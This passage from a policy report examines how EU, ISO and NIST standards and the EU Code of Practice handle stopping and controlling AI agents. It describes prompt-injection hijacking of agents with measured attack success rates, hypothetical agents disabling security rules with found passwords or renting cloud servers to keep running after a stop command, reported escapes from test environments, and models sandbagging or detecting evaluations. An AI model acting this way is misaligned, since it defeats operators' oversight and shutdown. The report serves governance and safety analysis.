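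The drafts show how JTC 21 handles a subject for which it has a mandate. Article 14 includes a stop function, and the Commission has asked for standards that cover every element of the article, but the committee still appears to be leaving the time limit and the success rate to each provider. A mandate for frontier models might therefore produce another standard that leaves these values to providers. The missing mandate explains why JTC 21 has not started on such models, but not why its human oversight work contains no general threshold.

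### EN 18286, the first finished standard

One of the ten areas, quality management, has a standard with legal effect. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission made the citation through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard supporting the AI Act and notes that it gives providers a presumption of conformity with Article 17. Providers have time to prepare, because the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* puts the start of most high-risk duties at December 2027, after a postponement.

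Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, life cycle control, documentation and consistency. Under the October 2025 draft, the provider must write a strategy for complying with the Act, assign responsibilities, ensure its staff are competent, and control its data, suppliers and any changes to its products. After a sale, it must monitor how the system performs, report serious incidents and correct the causes of failures.

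The Commission wanted a new document for this even though ISO/IEC 42001 already existed, because it found that the international standard's goals and definitions did not match the Act's. The difference is clearest in the word "quality", which in the October 2025 draft means that a product fulfils regulatory requirements. A note distinguishes this from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, where quality includes what customers expect.

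The standard omits most of what a stop test would need. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions human oversight among the subjects the standard addresses, which is true in a limited sense. The draft lists human oversight among the Act's essential requirements and requires the provider to choose how to meet each one. The provider can use another harmonised standard, a common specification, some other standard or its own technical solution. If it relies on either of the last two, it must document and justify the measures and hold objective evidence that they meet the requirement.

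A harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal has an Annex ZA that matches its clauses to articles of the law, and the presumption of conformity covers only what that annex lists. In the October 2025 draft, the annex listed the article on monitoring products after sale, the first sentence of the article on technical documentation, and Article 17(1), but not Article 14, which covers human oversight.

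Suppose the supplier of the applicant-ranking system follows EN 18286 perfectly, but the system's stop button fails one time in 50. An authority has to presume that the supplier's quality management complies with Article 17, but this presumption doesn't cover the button. The supplier must show separately that recruiters can stop the system. Without a harmonised standard on human oversight, it has to argue from its own evidence that a button that works 49 times in 50 is good enough.

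A frontier model developer could adopt EN 18286 voluntarily and get a decent procedure for handling incidents, but this would not give the model a presumption of conformity, because Article 17 applies to providers of high-risk systems.

### What a mandate for general-purpose models would require

The AI Act provides for harmonised standards on general-purpose models. Under Article 40(1), a model that conforms to such a standard gets the same kind of presumption of conformity as a high-risk system. Under Article 40(2), as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the Commission "shall issue, without undue delay," standardisation requests covering "all requirements" for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", the obligations in two sections of Chapter V. Those sections set out the duties of model providers, including the extra duties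 for models with systemic risk.

Article 40(2) clearly requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems, covering all the requirements that apply to them. Whether it must also request standards for models depends largely on the phrase "as applicable". On one reading, the phrase lets the Commission request them when it considers them appropriate, and the Commission's conduct fits this reading. But Article 40(1) uses the same phrase only to match each product with its own rules, so that systems are subject to one chapter and models to another. If the phrase has the same meaning in Article 40(2), the Commission must request standards for models too, and its delay would be hard to justify 28 months after the Act entered into force.

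The first reading seems better, mainly because the duty for high-risk systems covers "all requirements" while the part on models refers only to "obligations". The legislature could easily have repeated "all" if it had wanted complete coverage of both. Even on the second reading, a request that dealt with documentation and ignored loss of control might satisfy the text.

Article 40(2) is more definite about energy. It requires the Commission to request deliverables on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, without the qualifier "as applicable". None of the ten areas in the June 2025 request concerns energy.

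As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have issued a standardisation request for general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk, or published a draft of one. The news service MLex reports in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission is delaying such standards to test the Code of Practice first. The Commission confirms in its FAQ that the standards under development "focus specifically on high-risk AI systems".

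One argument for waiting is that providers following the Code will try different methods, and a committee that started later could standardise the ones that worked. A standard written too early might commit the whole industry to a poor test. However, the Commission could issue a request now with a distant deadline, and the committee could study the Code's results while it drafted.

Waiting also prevents the Commission from using its legal fallback. Article 41 allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when harmonised standards are missing. These bring the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, and providers who depart from them must justify their own solution as at least equivalent. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, this power extends to general-purpose models and is subject to two conditions, both of which the Commission must meet.

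The first condition is that the Commission has requested a harmonised standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline, departed from what the Commission asked for or paid too little attention to fundamental rights. The second is that the Official Journal contains no reference to a standard covering the requirements in question, and none is likely to appear within a reasonable period.

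For human oversight of high-risk systems, the first condition looks satisfied. The request set a deadline of 31 August 2025, and the draft went out for comment almost a year later. The second condition is harder to meet while JTC 21 is working through comments on a complete draft, since the Commission would have to argue that no citation was expected. For models with systemic risk, the first condition is not met because there has been no request to refuse or deliver late. The Commission therefore cannot use Article 41 to write a controllability requirement for frontier AI, even if it knew what to require.

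In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes to the general rules on European standards that would clarify when it can fall back on common specifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The changes would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the official European bodies, under defined conditions, and let other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. The need for a test of whether frontier agents obey a stop command could plausibly count as both. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal before it can become law.

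## NIST's work on AI risk and agent security

NIST is a measurement institute within the US Department of Commerce, and its guidance on AI is voluntary. It keeps some of the country's reference clocks and sells materials whose composition it has measured, such as peanut butter, which laboratories use to check their instruments.

NIST can write strict requirements when the law gives them a use. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data have to use products that meet its standard for cryptographic modules, and accredited laboratories test them against it. NIST has no comparable task for the control of AI agents. It first produced general guidance on AI risk, then a large amount of work on agents in 2026. Some of that work comes closer to addressing loss of control than anything from SC 42 or JTC 21.

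### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The central chapter, *AI RMF Core* (2023), lists 72 outcomes for an organisation to work towards, grouped under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Organisations can choose the outcomes that suit them, and NIST warns against using the list as a checklist.

Two of the outcomes concern stopping an AI system. Under one of them, Manage 2.4, the organisation has mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. NIST sets no test or time limit for this outcome. A companion playbook suggests actions for each outcome. The action for Manage 2.4, as given in EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a summary by a US privacy group, is to apply "protocols, resources,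 and metrics" to decisions about deactivating a system. Those metrics would help a manager decide when to switch an agent off but would not show whether the shutdown mechanism works.

Measure 2.6 goes further. To meet it, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". Its safety metrics should reflect "response times for AI system failures", so a developer following this outcome might well record how many seconds the system takes to halt after a stop command. But NIST does not specify which failures to time or how many trials to run, and the remaining risk only has to stay within a tolerance that the organisation itself sets. ISO/IEC 42001 and the European draft on risk management similarly let the provider set the pass threshold.

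NIST also allows for risks that nobody can yet measure. Under Measure 1.1, an organisation documents any risk that it "will not – or cannot" measure, and under Measure 3.2 it considers other ways to track such risks. A developer that doesn't know how to test whether its agent would resist a shutdown could therefore follow the framework by writing that down. Documenting the gap is more honest than inventing a number, but it doesn't help customers compare the agent with another developer's.

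NIST is now revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which would leave both outcomes unchanged.

In July 2024 NIST added a companion on generative AI, which President Biden had ordered the year before. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's summary, it covers risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known by its subtitle as the Generative AI Profile, lists twelve:

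- information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- confabulation, meaning confident false statements
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

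The Profile's list of risks does not include loss of control. The similar-sounding entry "Human-AI configuration" concerns people who trust a system too much, treat it as human or become attached to it. The Profile does suggest that organisations set specific criteria for deactivating a system and review them regularly. In mid-2024 most generative AI products answered questions and had few ways to act on the answers, which may be why NIST gave more space to the content a model might produce than to actions it might take.

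### From safety institute to standards centre

The part of NIST that tests frontier models began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in late 2023. Its first major guidance, a draft called AI 800-1, advised developers on how to foresee and prevent deliberate misuse of their models, such as for biological weapons or cyberattacks. A second draft followed in January 2025. Both drafts address people who intend harm, so they do not cover an agent that ignores its own operator.

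In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its stated aims were to develop voluntary standards, evaluate risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, assess American and foreign models, and resist what the department considered burdensome regulation abroad. Loss of control was not among the named risks. CAISI also became industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI, according to *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) from ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards work. CAISI continued to test frontier models, but safety became a less prominent part of its purpose.

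Later documents in the 800 series are mostly about measurement. A January 2026 draft of AI 800-2 sets out practices for running automated benchmarks on language models and reporting the results. These practices would help two laboratories get similar results from a stop test, but someone would still have to write the test. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on hidden data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Hiding the data prevents developers from training their models on the test questions, and a stop test would need the same protection.

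The terminology changed again on 29 September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. CAISI has therefore become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and "SI agent" in its publications means an AI agent.

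### Hijacking and uninstructed action

A company can lose control of what its AI agent does even when there is no attacker. In an attack that security researchers call prompt injection, an agent moving customer records might open an email containing hidden text that tells it to send a copy of the records to a stranger, and do so. With no outsider involved, the same agent might find that a security rule blocks the transfer, then use an administrator's password it has found to switch the rule off and finish the job.

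NIST had measured the first problem by January 2025. Its researchers gave an agent ordinary office tasks in a simulated workplace and planted malicious instructions in the material it would read. The best existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. The researchers and their British counterparts then devised new attacks, and the best of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent when the testers tried each attack 25 times.

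The model in that experiment is long out of date, but the method shows that NIST could already supply most of a testable requirement for hijacking: a property (resistance to malicious instructions), a metric (the share of attacks that worked), a test method and a defined set of conditions. It lacked only a pass threshold. The experiment also shows how badly a fixed test can mislead. If a standard had specified the older attacks and allowed a success rate of 15 per cent, the agent would have passed, although a better attacker could hijack it four times in five.

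Uninstructed action is harder to test in this way. In a hijacking test, the tester plants an instruction, and the agent fails if it follows it. To test whether an agent would switch off a security rule without being told to, the tester has to guess which circumstances would lead it to do so. If the agent never does so in a thousand runs, it may be reliable, the tester may have chosen the wrong circumstances, or the agent may have detected the test, as some models can.

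CAISI asked the public about both problems in January 2026, in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Quantum Zeitgeist's *NIST RFI* summarises the request's concerns as hijacking, corrupted training data and harm that arises without malicious input. Such harm can come from misaligned goals or from specification gaming, in which a model satisfies its objective as written but defeats its purpose. CAISI asked how to measure agent security and how to "constrain and monitor the extent of agent access", in the words of a NIST news item (2026). It planned to use the answers to develop voluntary guidelines.

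In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments on NIST's request for information. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reviewed the comments for NIST in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* and found wide agreement that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Commenters also wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

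Treating loss of control as a branch of security is practical because NIST has decades of experience in the field and companies already employ people to do the work. The drawback is that cybersecurity is mostly about keeping intruders out, whereas an agent that misuses a password already has access through an account the company gave it.

### Identity, permissions and isolation

On 17 February 2026, NIST brought its agent work together under the AI Agent Standards Initiative. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with one another, and research on agent security and identity. Its main purpose is to encourage adoption. NIST worries that companies will hold back from using agents that they cannot rely on or that cannot connect to other systems, and the announcement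 does not mention loss of control. The initiative's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), promises security evaluations that would allow "consumer comparison". Buyers can compare agents only if testers have measured them in the same way, so this promise is closer to a performance requirement than the rest of the initiative is.

The most developed part of this work concerns agent identity. On 5 February NIST released a concept paper on how to identify agents and authorise what they do. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes the plan as a laboratory demonstration with commercially available products, leading to a practical guide. The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out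 ten principles for the project. Under these principles, each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access is minimal, temporary and revocable. People approve the riskier steps, and the agent cannot alter the log of its actions. NIST concedes that standards and products do not yet fully satisfy every principle.

In August 2025, as part of a related project, NIST proposed a set of "overlays", each a selection from its general catalogue of security controls, adjusted for one use of AI. There are separate overlays for single agents and for groups of agents. They specify which safeguards a security team should put around an agent, but include little about how the agent should respond to a command.

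These tools do not all help equally with the two problems.

| Safeguard | When an outsider hijacks the agent | When the agent acts against its operator unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Screening emails and web pages for hidden instructions | Can stop the attack before the agent acts | No effect, since there is no hidden instruction to find |
| Checking the identity of whoever gives the agent orders | Keeps impostors from directing it | No effect on what the agent does by itself |
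| Giving each agent its own identity and credentials | Shows which agent the attacker used | Shows which agent acted, and lets the operator revoke its access |
| Minimal permissions | Limit what the attacker can gain | Limit what the agent can do |
| Isolation from other systems and the internet | Cuts the attacker's route in or out | Keeps the agent contained unless it finds a gap |

Permissions and isolation serve both purposes because they work regardless of why the agent acts. Biometric Update describes one of NIST's principles as keeping what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. This matches the ISO/IEC view that control comes from outside the AI system. If the agent moving customer records has no permission to change security rules, it can't change them, whether it tries because of a hidden email or to finish its task.

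Separate identities would help with the 40 copies from the earlier example. If each copy has its own credentials, the operator can cancel all 40 sets from one screen and see from the logs what each copy did. If they all use a manager's password, cancelling it locks the manager out too, and the logs show only that "the manager" placed orders. But the operator cannot cancel an account that a copy has opened for itself with a cloud company.

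Minimal permissions also have a limit, because an agent needs some permissions to be useful. An agent that has to delete old records after copying them must be able to delete records, and an access system usually cannot distinguish a deletion the operator wanted from one the operator would never have approved. Isolation is only as effective as its barrier. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop pointed out that cutting off one computer may not contain an agent with access to many tools and services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They wanted better ways to contain an agent by withdrawing its permissions wherever it holds them.

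### The October 2026 practices on control incidents

On 16 October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, NIST's first guidance devoted to agents that act against their operators. It contains ten voluntary practices, written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The guidance followed a summer in which several frontier developers disclosed that models had escaped their test environments, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* recounts.

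The three agencies define an "SI control incident" as an agent taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the rules or safeguards its operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies give the example of an agent that spends money without authorisation. An agent that switches off a security rule to finish its job would also fit the definition. The agencies also include a category for near-misses.

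A footnote excludes hijacking, because the agencies count an action as instructed if the agent was following a hidden instruction. Parnes (2026), a security executive, objects to this exclusion in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and also to the lack of attention to identity in the advice on monitoring. The first objection has some force, since a company whose records have leaked suffers the same harm either way, and in the first hour its staff may be unable to tell which kind of incident they have. The distinction is still worth making afterwards, because hijacking can often be remedied by screening the agent's inputs, while uninstructed action may call for retraining the model.

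For a stop requirement, however, the cause should not matter. An agent that keeps running after an authorised stop command has failed, whether it followed instructions on a web page or continued on its own. A drafter who borrowed the October definition would have to remove the word "uninstructed", or the standard would excuse one of these two kinds of failure.

Some of the practices would be strict if followed fully. The agencies advise organisations to let an agent contact only approved network addresses, through a gateway the organisation monitors, and to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They also advise designing security on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This is a considerable change from the 2023 framework, in which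 the system might fail but was not expected to try to escape.

The agencies say the organisation should build mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity", but they set no time limit for "rapidly". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, which covers all ten practices, adds that the organisation should automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents. Before restarting them, the organisation should check that the shutdown mechanisms, monitors and network limits all work.

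It should also check that its improved safeguards would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. A replay shows clearly whether the new monitor raises an alarm at the step where the agent took the password. But it tests the safeguards against only one recorded sequence, and a live agent that met the new monitor might act differently.

The practices supply a property to test for, through their definition of a control incident, and parts of a test method, but no metric for comparing developers. Two companies with identical agents could report quite different numbers of incidents per thousand runs, because the definition covers only "significant" actions and includes breaches of "implicit" policies, terms that companies could interpret differently. The agencies tell each organisation to write its own severity scores, and they list a common scoring system as future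 work. The practices' threshold for starting or resuming a training run is that the organisation's senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk.

The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. A court using them could easily ask whether the developer had a shutdown mechanism and had checked it, but they would give the court little help in deciding how reliable the mechanism had to be.

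The reporting practices may matter more for a future standard. Under these practices, organisations should share control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA and explain, where they can, why the agent acted as it did. A few hundred well-described incidents would begin to show which conditions make agents fail to stop. Drafters would have to interpret the reports carefully, because reporting is voluntary beyond what the law requires and the developers with the best monitors may report the most incidents.

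NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announces an update to its main guide on responding to security incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the first part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, while a second part, on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, is only a possibility. Participants at the May workshop had warned that an agent's failures may unfold faster than people can respond, which suggests that a useful stop mechanism would often have to trigger automatically. NIST also plans to convene a task group on the monitoring and containment of agents, through a consortium that includes developers. The group's members commented on the October practices before publication and would be well placed to propose a time limit for shutdown, although the subjects NIST has announced for them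 are incident response and strategy.

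## Loss of control in the EU Code of Practice

NIST's October practices mostly cover what a developer should do after an agent has acted against its operator. By contrast, developers who sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess in advance the risk of losing control of each frontier model, and to hold the model back if they find the risk unacceptable. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

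### Systemic risk and why the EU wrote a code

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) starts from the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. The Act defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

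Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk AI system to a supersonic aircraft and a model with systemic risk to a powerful jet engine that could go into many kinds of aircraft. The engine may be dangerous before anyone has decided where to use it, which is why the Act assesses such models by their capabilities, whereas JTC 21's drafts begin with a system's intended purpose. The legislature had considered loss of control before anyone drafted the Code. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions unintended problems of control over models poorly aligned with human intent, as well as models that copy themselves or train other models.

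Article 55 sets out the extra duties for providers of these models. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, summarises them as evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against cyberattack. Article 55 does not specify how much evaluation or mitigation is enough. A harmonised standard would normally supply that detail. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but standards are not expected to be adopted until August 2027 or later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to cover the interval.

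The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code, which took nine months. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code came out on 10 July 2025, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way for providers to demonstrate compliance. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's guide, says that signatories should benefit from a presumption of compliance, but the chapter's statement of objectives rules out treating adherence as "conclusive evidence of compliance". Signatories may also rely on international standards that cover the same ground, so if SC 42 published a good stop test, a developer could use it without any change to the Code.

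### The definition and the sources of risk

The Code defines loss of control as losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A stop command tests only the last of these. A developer may be able to shut a model down but unable to modify it, for example if the model keeps its old goals through repeated retraining. "Reliably" implies some rate of success, but Samwald and colleagues do not give one.

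Other definitions of loss of control vary considerably. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed those used in the AI literature and in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. According to a summary by their employer, Apollo Research, some definitions concern a loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others apply only when there is no clear path to regaining control. Some cover failures that already occur, and others implicitly require highly advanced AI. The paper lists the Code and California's Senate Bill 53 among recent legal frameworks on loss of control. The Code's wording is fairly broad. An agent that ignored its operator for an hour and then stopped would arguably fall within it, although the risk would also have to be large enough to count as systemic.

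The Code's Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk. Some are capabilities, such as operating autonomously, evading human oversight, self-replicating or recognising an evaluation. Others are propensities, or tendencies, such as resisting changes to its goals, seeking power or colluding with other AI systems. The rest concern a model's circumstances, including the tools it can use, the degree of human oversight and the security of the computers it runs on.

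These categories help explain how a failure happens. The model described earlier, which opened cloud accounts to keep working after a stop command, needed the ability to fill in a registration form, a tendency to keep going, and access to the internet and to a means of payment. A developer could intervene on any of these. The appendix does not rank the sources or give a threshold for any of them.

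### One model through the procedure

In that example, the developer discovered the behaviour three months after release. Suppose instead that the developer has signed the Code and is preparing to release the model, which already behaves this way on some long tasks. Whether the Code's procedure reveals the behaviour depends largely on the developer's choices.

The developer first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a document describing how it assesses risks and decides whether they are acceptable. The Code sets the deadlines and the topics the Framework must cover, but leaves the content to the developer. The developer must finish the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In the Framework, the developer must also estimate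 when its models will reach a higher level of risk than any they have reached so far.

The next step is risk identification. Every signatory must assess four risks for every model with systemic risk: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A developer must therefore analyse loss of control even if it considers the risk far-fetched.

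The developer then writes scenarios in which the risk could occur. The Code requires "appropriate" scenarios but does not specify their number, subject or level of detail. A developer might write one about a model copying its own weights to an outside server, because researchers have discussed that possibility for years, but overlook a model that leaves its weights in place and rents more computing power to continue a task. The later steps build on these scenarios, so a scenario omitted here could be missing from all of them.

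#### Evaluations

The developer's evaluations must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Appendix 3 requires them to have internal validity (the result is accurate within the test), external validity (the result is a fair guide to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility. The developer must try to draw out the model's full abilities and tendencies, and minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by underperforming on purpose. The evaluations must also match the conditions in which the developer expects customers to use the model.

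The last rule could expose the problem. A model with no internet access and no payment card cannot open a cloud account, so a test in a sealed environment would find nothing. If customers will give the model both, the test set-up should include equivalents. The Code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, which partly makes up for a missing scenario. But the developer decides whether to test a stop command sent halfway through a long task. The Code names broad kinds of evaluation, such as benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations, without prescribing any particular test for loss of control.

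Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. A PhD or three years of relevant work can qualify a member of the evaluation team, and the developer must later hand over at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These figures all concern the testers and their records, and the Code has no comparable figure for how the model must behave.

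A stop test could also become necessary under Appendix 3.3, which requires a developer to test its shutdown mechanism if it argues that the risk is acceptable because it can shut the model down. This applies even though a shutdown mechanism is not among the chapter's eight examples of safety mitigations, which include filtering training data, monitoring outputs and restricting access to vetted users. The test has to be as broad and deep as the developer's reliance on the mechanism warrants, and has to consider whether anything has circumvented, deactivated or subverted it. A developer that relied on the model's good behaviour would have to test that instead.

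#### External evaluators

External evaluators must also assess the model. They must have significant expertise in the risk and no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. The developer chooses them and must explain its choice to the AI Office.

A developer can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already gone through the procedure or was on the market before the Code. The second is when it searched early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the developer must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

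The second exception is reasonable in principle, since a rule that nobody can satisfy would stop every release. But it will probably matter more for loss of control than for cyber offence, where developers can hire from a large profession of security testers. The Code does not specify how much more cautious a developer must be without outside evaluators, so a developer that found none could add a paragraph about uncertainty and otherwise proceed much as before.

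#### Estimates, tiers and the safety margin

The developer uses the scenarios and test results to model how loss of control could occur and to estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. If two developers studied the same model and one reported "moderate" while the other reported "a 1 to 3 per cent chance of €50 million in damage", nobody could tell from those estimates whether they disagreed.

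The developer must also divide the risk of loss of control into tiers. It may use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but only for risks outside the list of four. The tiers must be measurable, though whether anyone can measure them well is a separate problem. They must refer to the model's capabilities and may also refer to its propensities, and at least one must lie above the model's present level.

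The emphasis on capability suits biological weapons better than loss of control. A model that cannot help anyone make a pathogen is safe in that respect, whatever its tendencies. But almost any useful agent is able to ignore a stop command, and the developer wants to know how often it will. The developer could add a tier based on the share of stop commands the model obeys, but would still need a tier based on what the model can do. Our developer could comply by using a tier such as "can obtain computing power and run a copy of itself there without help", without recording how often the model tries to do this.

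The developer next adds a safety margin to allow for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that might fail. Suppose it has 50 self-replication tasks and considers a model too dangerous if it can complete 20 of them. If the developer suspects that its testers draw out only two-thirds of the model's ability, that alone would lower the limit to 13. Another developer with more faith in its testers might set the limit at 18. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin and leaves its size to the developer.

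#### The decision and the Model Report

The Code's strictest rule is that a developer may not proceed if it finds the risk unacceptable. It must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers development and use as well as sale, so it applies even to a model the company uses only internally. But developers set their own criteria for unacceptable risk, and a developer with loose criteria would rarely have to stop.

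The developer must justify its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report explains why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would fail. It also contains the evaluation results and any available reports from the external evaluators. The developer normally delivers the report by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The Code does not require the developer to wait for the Office's approval.

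If the evaluations missed the account-opening and a customer noticed it three months later, the developer would have to reconsider the report, because new evidence about the model's tendencies could undermine the case for release. It might also have to report a serious incident. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Renting a server with a customer's money is harder to classify. It could be a serious incident if it caused serious harm to property, or only a near miss, which the developer would consider in its own risk assessment.

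### What the Code leaves out of a testable requirement

| Part | What the Code fixes | What the developer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Humans can reliably direct, modify and shut down the model | How reliable is reliable enough |
| Metric | Tiers must be measurable and refer to capabilities | What to measure |
| Test method | Quality criteria for evaluations, and rules on staff, time and outside evaluators | The tests |
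| Conditions | The set-up must match expected use | Tasks, tools, permissions and length of run |
| Pass threshold | The risk must be "acceptable", with a margin | The level of acceptable risk and the size of the margin |

The Code defines the property to be tested, and its definition suits frontier AI better than the ISO/IEC one because it refers to humans and to reliability. The Code also gives partial rules for the test method and conditions, but it doesn't specify a metric or a pass threshold.

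Samwald and colleagues describe the best methods for ensuring the safety of these models as "an evolving challenge" and want developers to be free to use better ones as they appear. NIST's hijacking experiment, in which new attacks soon made the older test misleading, supports their view. But the Code could have set a fixed threshold without fixing the test, for example by requiring that a model obey at least 99 per cent of stop commands in the best test available at the time, although its drafters would have had to justify that figure.

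This freedom makes results hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds this problem even in biological risk, where developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. She proposes a public taxonomy of the choices developers make, such as what they mean by "safe" and when they stop testing, without prescribing those choices. The Office could then see, for example, that one developer had run 3,000 stop trials and another 30, but it would still have to decide whether 30 was too few.

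Two signatories' frameworks from 2025 define unacceptable loss-of-control risk very differently. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) set a numerical limit. xAI would deploy a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) had two levels of "instrumental reasoning" and no numbers. A model reached the lower level if it was aware enough of its situation, and able enough to evade basic oversight, that without further safeguards Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reached the higher level if Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs.

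An outsider could check xAI's limit fairly easily, but it has little to do with stopping a model, since an honest agent could openly refuse to stop. The limit also measures a propensity, which the Code allows to supplement a capability tier but not replace it. Google's levels concern control directly, but they depend on what its staff feel able to rule out, so a more sceptical team might place the same model one level higher. Neither company's threshold can be converted into the other's. The Code requires signatories with a model on the market to reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, so either company may since have changed its approach.

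### Who signed

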